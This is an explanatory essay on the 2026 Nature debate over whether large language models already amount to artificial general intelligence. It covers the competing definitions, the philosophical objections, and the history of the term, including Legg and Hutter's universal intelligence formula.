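# Has artificial general intelligence arrived? The February 2026 exchange in Nature between Chen and colleagues and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

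## What was published in Nature in February 2026, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad, flexible cognitive ability comparable to a human's. Researchers have mostly spoken of it as something still to come. On 2 February 2026, the journal *Nature* published online an essay titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued that AGI is already here (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). About two weeks later, *Nature* ran a short letter in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus disagreed.

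Neither group ran a new experiment for the exchange. Both considered the same kind of machine, but they disagreed first about what "general intelligence" means and then about which facts matter.

### The terms

The machines are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An LLM is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

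Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key. Scores are easy to compute and advertise. The two groups disagree, among other things, about how much these scores reveal about a model's work outside the test.

The Turing test dates from 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what he called the imitation game, which asks whether a machine can pass as human in a typed conversation. He did not use the term AGI. Erika Johnson, who wrote the San Diego university's own account of the essay, mentions that another group there ran such a test on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and published the result in March 2025. Judges took the model for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans. Chen and his co-authors were then in the middle of a year of discussions about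 whether AGI had arrived.

AGI has no agreed definition, and small differences in wording matter. Chen and colleagues started from an informal one, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which readers quoted in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report that the philosophy news site Daily Nous ran on the day the essay appeared. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, had earlier defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Because Marcus requires reliability, a system that can do nearly everything a person can, but now and then fails badly at something easy without warning, has a fair claim to be AGI under the first definition and almost none under his.

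People also still use the term without defining it, though both sides of the February exchange were more careful. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

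### The essay

The essay, on pages 36 to 40 of volume 650, argues that current LLMs are already artificial general intelligence by reasonable standards. Chen gave Johnson a more careful version, saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." This ties the standard for machines to the one people already apply to each other, so the argument for the thesis is based on what the models can be seen to do.

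Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science who also works on the foundations of physics. Mikhail Belkin is a professor of artificial intelligence, data science and computer science who studies the theory of machine learning. Leon Bergen holds a joint post in linguistics and computer science. David Danks works across data science, philosophy and policy, and is interested in the ethics of AI. Daily Nous placed Danks at the University of Virginia, but UC San Diego lists him among its own faculty. Chen credits UC San Diego's structure for the collaboration and says the four would not otherwise have met.

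The essay is a Comment, a form of opinion article, and not a finding that *Nature* has certified. Johnson describes it as invited by the journal. In a 2009 guide for authors, *Other submitted material*, Nature's editors called such pieces "often provocative expert opinion" and said that they commissioned them and did not consider unsolicited ones. The guide is old, but it is consistent with Johnson's description. PubMed, a catalogue of biomedical literature, files the essay under "News" and has no abstract for it. After several commenters at Daily Nous complained that the essay dealt with serious objections in a paragraph each, Martin Peterson, one of the few there who found it convincing, reminded the others that it was a comment and not a peer-reviewed paper.

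### The reply

The letter is on page 792 of the same volume, under the title "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence". It has room for little beyond the claim itself, so Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give their full argument in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Marcus's Substack newsletter. The longer version was up by 17 February, when a blogger quoted from it in *Everything Seems All Right When We’re Poisoning Pigeons in the Park* (2026). They also posted it as a preprint, a manuscript that researchers make public without waiting for a journal, under the letter's title, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. In the Substack text they describe Chen and colleagues as "writing in this journal", so they evidently drafted it with *Nature* in mind.

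Their thesis is that those who announce AGI have mistaken increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself.

Quattrociocchi, the first author, is a professor of computer science at Sapienza University of Rome, where he directs a centre for data science. He studies how information spreads and how people judge it and, according to his Scientific American author page, large language models (LLMs). Capraro is an associate professor at the University of Milan-Bicocca who studies human behaviour and has written a book on how LLMs could affect behavioural economics. Marcus is a cognitive psychologist, professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought.

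People who share the reply nevertheless tend to treat it as Marcus's. The blogger of 17 February introduced the quotation with "Gary Marcus and friends", and another blog post, *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), listed Marcus first. Academic citations have kept the right order, for instance in the reference list of *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret what AI systems achieve. The mistake is understandable, because the long version appears in Marcus's newsletter under an introduction he signed, and he is by far the best known of the three, as a persistent critic of large claims for language models.

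Marcus had been in nearly the same dispute before, and had used nearly the same headline. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) answered Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research and Peter Norvig, formerly Google's director of research, who had just argued that AGI was "already here". The models of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026, so a reader may see the repetition as consistency or as a reflex. Marcus also makes predictions, but their accuracy is a separate question from whether the *Nature* reply is right.

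The order of the names matters because part of the reply comes out of Quattrociocchi's research in Rome. He co-authored three of the sixteen references in the Substack version, and those three supply nearly all of its direct evidence that LLMs and people reach their judgements in different ways. A reader's opinion of Marcus therefore doesn't settle whether that evidence is sound.

### What the dispute turns on

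Capraro boiled the reply down to three complaints in a post on social media, which the author of *AGI has NOT been achieved* relayed on 18 February. In paraphrase, they are these:

1. Those who claim AGI have shifted the definition of general intelligence. It used to rest on robustness, generalisation and reliability, and they now rest it on behaviour that matches benchmarks.
2. They confuse doing well on benchmarks with being able to handle novelty.
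3. They ignore that the same output can come from entirely different processes.

These complaints call for quite different kinds of evidence.

The first question is what people used to mean by AGI. Robustness here means that a system keeps working when conditions change, and generalisation means that it copes with cases unlike the ones it learned from. If Capraro is right, Chen and colleagues could be correct by their own definition and still not have shown that AGI in the older sense has arrived. Readers can check this against the older definitions, and new models won't change the answer. Each side suspects that commercial interests have shifted the standard for AGI, though in opposite directions. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues think that profit-minded industry leaders ask for too much, such as perfect reliability, which nobody demands of an individual human. Quattrociocchi and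 colleagues note that the weaker definitions spread while commercial incentives grew.

The second complaint is empirical. A person's passing score on a hard medical exam is informative because people who can pass usually have a good deal of other competence that the exam didn't test. Nobody can assume that this link holds for LLMs, or that it fails, without testing them on unfamiliar problems. The answer may differ from one generation of models to the next, so a verdict that was fair in February 2026 could be out of date by December.

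The third point is philosophical. Chen and colleagues hold that we judge other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving and "do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", as Daily Nous quotes them, and that machines deserve the same treatment. Capraro replies that the same behaviour can have different causes, since two systems can give the same answer when only one of them has weighed any evidence. Alfredo Vannacci made a related point in a further letter, *AI and the human mind*, which *Nature* published on 9 April 2026. He argued that we credit humans with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, but that we do have another explanation for LLMs, because we know they work by statistical prediction of text. He grants that the details are hard to trace. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a later post for Italian readers, he adds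 that a system can be complex without being mysterious.

The second and third complaints fit together less well than they appear to in a numbered list. If a future model handled every unfamiliar situation anyone could devise, the second complaint would no longer apply, but the third still would, because the model's success would still be output. Conversely, someone who accepts behaviour as good evidence of intelligence can still side with the reply, on the ground that models do not yet show the right behaviour.

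The first complaint seems to matter more, given the standards it names. A machine's behaviour over a wide enough range of cases shows whether it has robustness, generalisation and reliability. If that is what AGI originally meant, then the inner process is not part of the definition. The inner process can still give a reason to expect failures that the tests have missed, which is a weaker role but not a trivial one.

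Capraro's summary also leaves out some arguments from the long version. There, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite AI's modest economic effects so far, play down the proofs that models have found for open mathematical problems, and object that LLMs lack persistent goals and rely on people to set and check their work. The two sides partly agree about goals. Chen and colleagues concede, in a passage that a reader copied out at Daily Nous, that present-day LLMs "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted". But they deny that intelligence requires this, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, who spoke only when asked a question.

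## Why did Chen and colleagues conclude that AGI has arrived?

The essay makes one large factual claim, that current LLMs perform at the level of human experts in many fields. Most of the rest is about concepts: what general intelligence is, what it doesn't require, and what counts as evidence of it. The philosophers who objected mostly left the factual claim alone and went after the concepts. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

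1. A system is generally intelligent if its cognitive abilities are broad and deep enough, and clear cases, above all human beings, show what "enough" means.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk, act and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
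4. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person, so the same kind of evidence should do for both.
5. Current LLMs supply that evidence, and more of it than we usually have about any one person.
6. The standard objections point to things that humans happen to have but that intelligence doesn't need.

Therefore current LLMs are generally intelligent and, since they are artificial, AGI exists.

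Chen and colleagues say that no single test is definitive and that their case rests on accumulated evidence rather than proof. A critic therefore has to show either that the evidence is of the wrong kind or that there is too little of it.

### Breadth, depth and clear cases

Chen and colleagues start with the informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and then explain general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) quotes this explanation at length in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. Breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. A chess program has depth but no breadth, so its intelligence counts as narrow.

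Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), similarly treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim on generality, the "key property" they said machines had already achieved. Chen and his co-authors want depth as well, so they set the models a harder test.

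Chen and colleagues give no formula for how much is enough to count as general intelligence. They say any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They also reason from imagined cases, including aliens and oracles. They assume, as they think Turing would have, that humans are generally intelligent, and set aside the view that nothing is. Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, wasn't convinced. Turing had an exact notion of a universal computer, one that can do whatever any other computer can, but Easwaran doubts that he would have applied it to intelligence. If human abilities are themselves a lopsided collection, then matching them shows less generality than the word "general" suggests.

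The four things that general intelligence does not require do a good deal of work in the argument:

- **Perfection.** Nobody expects an ordinary physicist to match Einstein, or a biologist to match Darwin.
- **Universality.** No individual can do every cognitive task. An octopus can control eight arms independently and we can't, which nobody counts against us.
- **Human likeness.** The authors treat intelligence as a functional property, meaning that it depends on what a system can do and could exist in different materials. The human brain is one way of building it.
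- **Superintelligence.** A system can be generally intelligent without exceeding human ability. Chen told Johnson that people often run the two together.

In a sympathetic blog post, *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, Duraisamy (2026) identifies the question behind the first two as which human the machine is supposed to match. If the standard is a composite of the best expert in every field, no actual person qualifies as generally intelligent either.

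The legal philosopher Brian Leiter shared the essay with his readers in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, and one of them complained that Chen and colleagues lower their standard when it suits them. He said they excuse a model for falling short of the best number theorists because no human masters every discipline, although the model has memory, data and energy that no human has. He compared their argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, matching its path to a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The complaint has some merit, since an examiner learns less from an open-book exam than from a closed-book one. But it is about how impressive the performance is given the resources, and a system could use them wastefully and still have the ability.

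Feser argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if cognitive tasks are just the ones that need intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, because a good imitation would satisfy it, much as pyrite satisfies the definition of gold as a yellow metal. His third objection is that the definition lists what intelligence produces rather than saying what it is, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. The circularity objection seems the weakest, since Chen and colleagues have no closed definition, which is why they rely on clear cases. The imitation objection is harder to answer. A list of abilities can't distinguish real intelligence from a perfect imitation, so it is an adequate definition only if there is no difference between them, which Feser denies.

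Others doubt that "human-level" names a single level. The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", which would make the answer to the essay's title question yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and they reject the idea of a single scale on which it approaches and then passes human intelligence. An uneven profile is compatible with the view of Chen and colleagues, who do not require AI to resemble humans. But someone must still decide which gaps are small enough to ignore. The clear cases that Chen and colleagues offer, humans and calculators, give little help because neither has gaps of this kind.

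### The three tiers of evidence

Johnson describes the evidence as a cascade, with each tier more demanding than the one before.

| Tier | What it asks for | Met, according to the essay? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal olympiad performance, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
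| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not required |

Chen and colleagues don't require the superhuman tier for AGI, because hardly any human meets it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have already given. We plainly don't require people to show exceptional ability before we credit them with it.

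Franz-Peter Griesmaier was one of the few critics to dispute the expert tier with numbers. At Leiter Reports he cited Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the frontier of academic knowledge, on which models had scored between 2% and 14%. Those scores came from early 2025, and another commenter noted that they were already out of date. By September 2026, according to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.2% on the exam with the help of tools, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Its results on practical work were mixed, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The academic half of the expert tier therefore looks better supported than the half about practical reasoning.

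The evidence for the superhuman tier has changed more. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and near-simultaneous proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, but AI has begun to do the kind of thing that Chen and colleagues had said general intelligence does not require.

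The informal definition refers to *a* system, but such results often come from several. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it, so the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do. The same worry applied in February, when the olympiad gold that people cited belonged to an enhanced version of Google's Gemini. One commenter at Leiter Reports went further and denied that "an LLM" is a definite thing, arguing that only branding separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation from the next. That seems too strong, since the two models have different weights and get different scores. But a fair test of the essay's claim should try one model on every task.

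### Why behaviour is supposed to be enough

Everything so far concerns performance. The step from performance to intelligence rests on the comparison with how we judge other people.

Chen and colleagues use what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. When a stranger solves an unfamiliar problem, explains the solution and answers follow-up questions, the best explanation is that the stranger is intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue that we should make the same inference about LLMs.

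Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, agreed at Daily Nous that we judge people this way but denied that the same reasoning applies to LLMs. He argued that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, and we know a great deal about where LLMs came from. In his example, a quick glance in a grocery store is enough to tell that something grew on a tree. But if you learned that many people had spent a long time making things that only look like fruit, and that some of their products might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. Whether an answer came from a human brain or from a machine that engineers built to produce answers of that sort is likewise relevant evidence. Maudlin would give more credit to a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

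Salvaggio (2026) adds in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the developers designed their product to produce the signals by which we recognise thought. He calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.

Maudlin is right that the inference should include background knowledge, even if leaving it out sounds fairer. That leaves the question of how much this knowledge should lower our confidence that models are intelligent. Biting imitation fruit reveals that it is fake, and some test should likewise reveal a mere imitation of thought. If models keep passing tests that an imitation should fail, the suspicion that they are only imitating thought weakens. Maudlin disagrees. When another commenter asked him whether good enough performance alone could ever persuade him, he said it could not, because a large enough table of stored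 answers would perform just as well without any intelligence.

Feser thinks there is no inference to make. Stage magicians use methods that can only simulate magic, so nobody weighs "real magic" against "trickery" as rival explanations of the show. He thinks the methods of computing are just as plainly methods of simulation. One of his readers asked him to name a specific behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never show. Without such a behaviour, his position can't conflict with any test result, but it also gives no reason to expect the models to fail at anything.

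### The answers to objections

Critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots", claiming that they merely recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The olympiad results in the essay's expert tier are evidence against that prediction, because olympiads set new problems every year.

The more careful critics at Leiter Reports argued that LLMs can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. One, with a doctorate in AI, saw no evidence that models could produce original proofs or a song like "Eleanor Rigby", and no reason to expect any. The mathematical results of November 2026 have since shown that he was wrong about the proofs. Another commenter, who had written a book touching on the question, doubted that the distinction was much use. A model works in a space with so many dimensions that almost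 any new input lies outside the examples it has seen, so nearly everything it does with new material counts as extrapolation. A third thought that LLMs only interpolate, but that people also do so most of the time, even in science.

That doesn't settle what is going on inside the models. Bergen, one of the essay's authors, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review studies in which LLMs solve tasks once thought to need humanlike cognition, and others in which they fail in revealing ways. They warn against overly simple arguments that rule out AI cognition in advance, and against dismissing the differences between LLMs and people.

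A related objection is that a system trained on text knows only text. Chen and colleagues answer that language is "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". Salvaggio, who quotes this line, replies that a human reader has to supply the knowledge when unpacking the words.

Leiter had a more concrete worry. Legal scholars find that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter thinks this is because judges sometimes decide on grounds of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions doesn't learn the real reasons. This is a good example of knowledge that language fails to capture. But a commenter on his blog asked whether it shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. A clever law student would lack the same knowledge. Developers also no longer train models on text alone.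 They now use images too, and let models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

**World models.** Critics say that LLMs lack an inner representation of the physical world and therefore can't really understand it. The authors reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, someone who can say that a dropped glass would have broken on stone but not on carpet has a model of glasses and floors.

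Ali Hasan objected at Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which the authors don't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room answering Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the symbols. His answers are good, but he understands none of them. The man could also answer questions about what would have happened, so on the authors' account the room has a world model. They could accept that and say that the whole room understands, as many of Searle's opponents have, but they would need to argue for it. Their current answer gives people who don't already agree with them no reason to change their minds.

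There is also the empirical question of whether LLMs have a consistent picture of the world or a patchwork of good guesses. A commenter at Leiter Reports cited published evidence on both sides.

Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. They think the demand for a body, which people make only of AI, reflects an anthropocentric bias, a habit of judging everything by human standards.

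In a comment at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out an apparent contradiction in Chen and colleagues' argument. They began by characterising AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a *human* can do. That standard is already anthropocentric, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but by that standard it might not have AGI.

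Chen and colleagues could reply that they called the informal definition a starting point, and that the account of breadth and depth that follows it lists no motor skills. They could also say that "almost all" leaves room for the exceptions. Either way, their conclusion depends on which abilities they put on the list, and an opponent who thinks that handling the physical world is a core part of cognition will draw up a different list. Story has found a real gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

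Will Conner, another commenter there, thought that Chen and colleagues had answered a weak version of the objection. As he understands it, bodies matter because general intelligence involves getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. Hawking had a body and an environment all his life, so he is a poor example of intelligence without them. Newer systems can meet the feedback requirement more easily, since a model that runs code, reads the error message and tries again is getting feedback of a sort. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, would include other people in the environment. They argue that human intelligence is social and collective as well as embodied, so machines shouldn't be compared with isolated individuals.

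One objection is that LLMs need enormous amounts of data, while children learn a concept from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

This is true of chess but less convincing for *general* intelligence, because learning new things quickly is a large part of what people mean by it. A chess master who learned slowly might also be slow to learn the next game. Elisa Freschi argued at Daily Nous that the disparity is so large that it points to a different kind of learning, because a baby recognises a pattern whereas an LLM relies on the sheer quantity of data. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before the term became popular, told Musser in September that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet and would have read far less than we have.

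Two kinds of efficiency get mixed up in this argument. Training is still far less efficient than human learning. But a trained model can also learn within a task, and there the gap has narrowed a great deal. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Chen and colleagues' chess answer was weak in February, and they could now give a better one.

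Chen and colleagues say that hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods, is becoming less common. They add that it wouldn't disqualify a system from being AGI anyway, since people have false memories and cognitive biases and often state the resulting errors with confidence.

Freschi replied that human and model errors differ, even though the same words are used for both. A model picks the wrong statistical association rather than misperceiving something, so it makes mistakes that no person would make. Another commenter at Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is weak, and that her errors would probably be in those areas, while an LLM's errors are unpredictable.

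Chen and colleagues' answer refutes the crude objection that anything that makes things up can't be intelligent. They could also answer Freschi by repeating that intelligence need not be human-like, including in its mistakes. The point about predictable errors is more damaging, because it concerns whether anyone can rely on the system. If reliability is part of general intelligence, as Marcus holds, then how often a model is wrong without warning matters a lot.

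### Have the authors answered their critics?

The four do not seem to have published a reply to the letters in *Nature* from Quattrociocchi and colleagues and from Vannacci, or to the philosophers. Chen knew of at least one of the discussions, because he gave Leiter a link for readers to view the essay.

He has also presented the argument to a general audience in a talk for the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute, *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*. The undated abstract repeats that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved", by Turing's standards among others. It doesn't address the objections above, but it attributes the disagreement of so many experts to resistance that is part conceptual, part emotional and part commercial. Belkin had made the emotional point to Johnson in February, when he said that the subject challenges the belief that humans are uniquely intelligent.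 That may be true of many people, but explaining their motives doesn't answer the conceptual objections that Story and Maudlin made.

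## Was the meaning of AGI changed to make the claim true?

Capraro's first complaint is about history, so it can be checked against old papers. In their Substack text, Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that researchers introduced the term AGI for systems with robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that coping with novelty mattered more than success on a fixed set of tests. They say this understanding was "broadly stable for many years", until some people weakened it by equating AGI with benchmark scores and others replaced it with an economic standard. They cite three works for the stricter meaning, from 2007, 2014 and 2025. Those works support their case less than the citations suggest, and some passages support the other side.

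### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by the physicist Mark Gubrud. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes his definition in its briefing *AGI*. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He thus defined AGI partly by its usefulness at work, so a forerunner of the economic reading, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat as a late arrival, dates from the term's earliest known use.

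The term spread through a different group, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he needed a title for a book and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he preferred it to the alternatives. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss with jointly coining the term in 2002.

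In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the motive behind the term AGI. Some researchers thought their field had focused too narrowly on single tasks, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a "pejorative" that made everyone else's work look frivolous.

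The group's early definitions emphasise learning. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, called general intelligence "the ability to learn anything", and expected an AGI to acquire a very wide range of skills autonomously and improve its abilities through self-directed learning. The book's definition, which IBM quotes on a page about AGI, is the ability to solve problems "in a non-domain-restricted way", as a human can. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reports fairly broad agreement that a generally intelligent system should handle situations quite different from those its creators anticipated. A narrow system typically needs a human to reprogram it when the task changes a little.

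Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about the emphasis, but their claim that the meaning is stable is weaker. Goertzel himself says that AGI has no broadly accepted precise definition, only several closely related ones. He doesn't think this matters much, since biologists study viruses without having settled what "life" means. But in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers seem to share a goal because they use the same word. They list eight different things that researchers have meant by "generality" alone.

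Definitions of AGI did become weaker in one way that the reply doesn't mention, because they stopped requiring physical abilities. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. According to Scientific American, robots kept struggling with physical objects, and definitions of AGI moved away from physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This made AGI easier to achieve, but the 2025 work that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite for the strict standard leaves out physical abilities too.

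### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the oldest and most exact of the three works. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. They drew one idea from expert definitions of human intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, the environment sends the next observation and reward, and so on. Almost any game or test fits this pattern. The agent's universal intelligence is then

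$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, the rule that produces observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sign $\sum$ means that we add up the results over all of them.
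- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

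The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, so they reward agents that have it by giving simple environments more weight.

As a toy example, suppose only three environments exist. The first rewards the agent for pressing a different button from the one it pressed last time, the second rewards it for guessing how a biased coin will land, and the third is chess. The complexities are far too small to be realistic, and the rewards are invented. The specialist is a chess program that is nearly useless at anything else, while the generalist learns a little about everything.

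| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Specialist's reward | Weighted | Generalist's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching buttons | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Biased coin | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Chess | 5 | 0.03125 | 1.0 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.00625 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.06875** | | **0.18125** |

The generalist's score is more than two and a half times the specialist's. With a plain average of the rewards, the specialist would have scored higher, 0.40 to about 0.37, so the result in this example depends on the weights. Legg and Hutter make the same kind of comparison between Deep Blue and a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, and they conclude that Deep Blue has the lower universal intelligence.

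Legg and Hutter's measure partly supports the reply, because a machine can't earn a high score by mastering a few well-known tasks. They contrast Deep Blue with Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed.

This support is limited. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that robustness is at the core of the definition, but the formula is a weighted sum, which can be high even if the agent fails badly in some environments. An agent that does well nearly everywhere but occasionally fails without warning loses only the reward it missed, so the formula is less strict than Marcus's requirement of reliability.

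The formula also contains no human standard, and Legg and Hutter name no score at which an agent becomes generally intelligent. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. No one can calculate a language model's exact score either, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

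Critics have questioned the weights as well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) raises the more technical problem that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent rank as optimal. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple machines, but admitted they had no elegant solution.

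Legg and Hutter's formula fits worst with the reply's third complaint, that the same output can come from entirely different processes. Every term in the formula concerns either the environment or the reward that the agent collects there. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", and they discuss the case that Maudlin later raised at Daily Nous, a machine that merely looks up its answers in an enormous table. If such a machine really did well across a huge range of environments, they would count it as intelligent however it worked. They reply to Searle's Chinese room that understanding matters only so far as it affects performance.

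Quattrociocchi and colleagues can still cite the definition for its breadth, but not as part of a tradition that considers how behaviour is produced, since Legg and Hutter agree with Chen and his co-authors on that question. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* would have supported the reply better on this point. It argues that narrow AI relies on the programmer's intelligence and has none of its own, which concerns where a solution comes from as well as whether it works.

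### The survey that accepted the Turing test

The second work, also by Goertzel, is *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field. The reply cites it as a Springer publication, but it is a journal article published by the AGI Society. Goertzel reviewed several approaches to defining AGI, including mathematical, engineering and biological ones. He concluded that tests for whether human-level AGI had arrived might be "relatively straightforward", and gave as examples the Turing test and a robot that could graduate from school or university. He thought measuring partial progress was harder.

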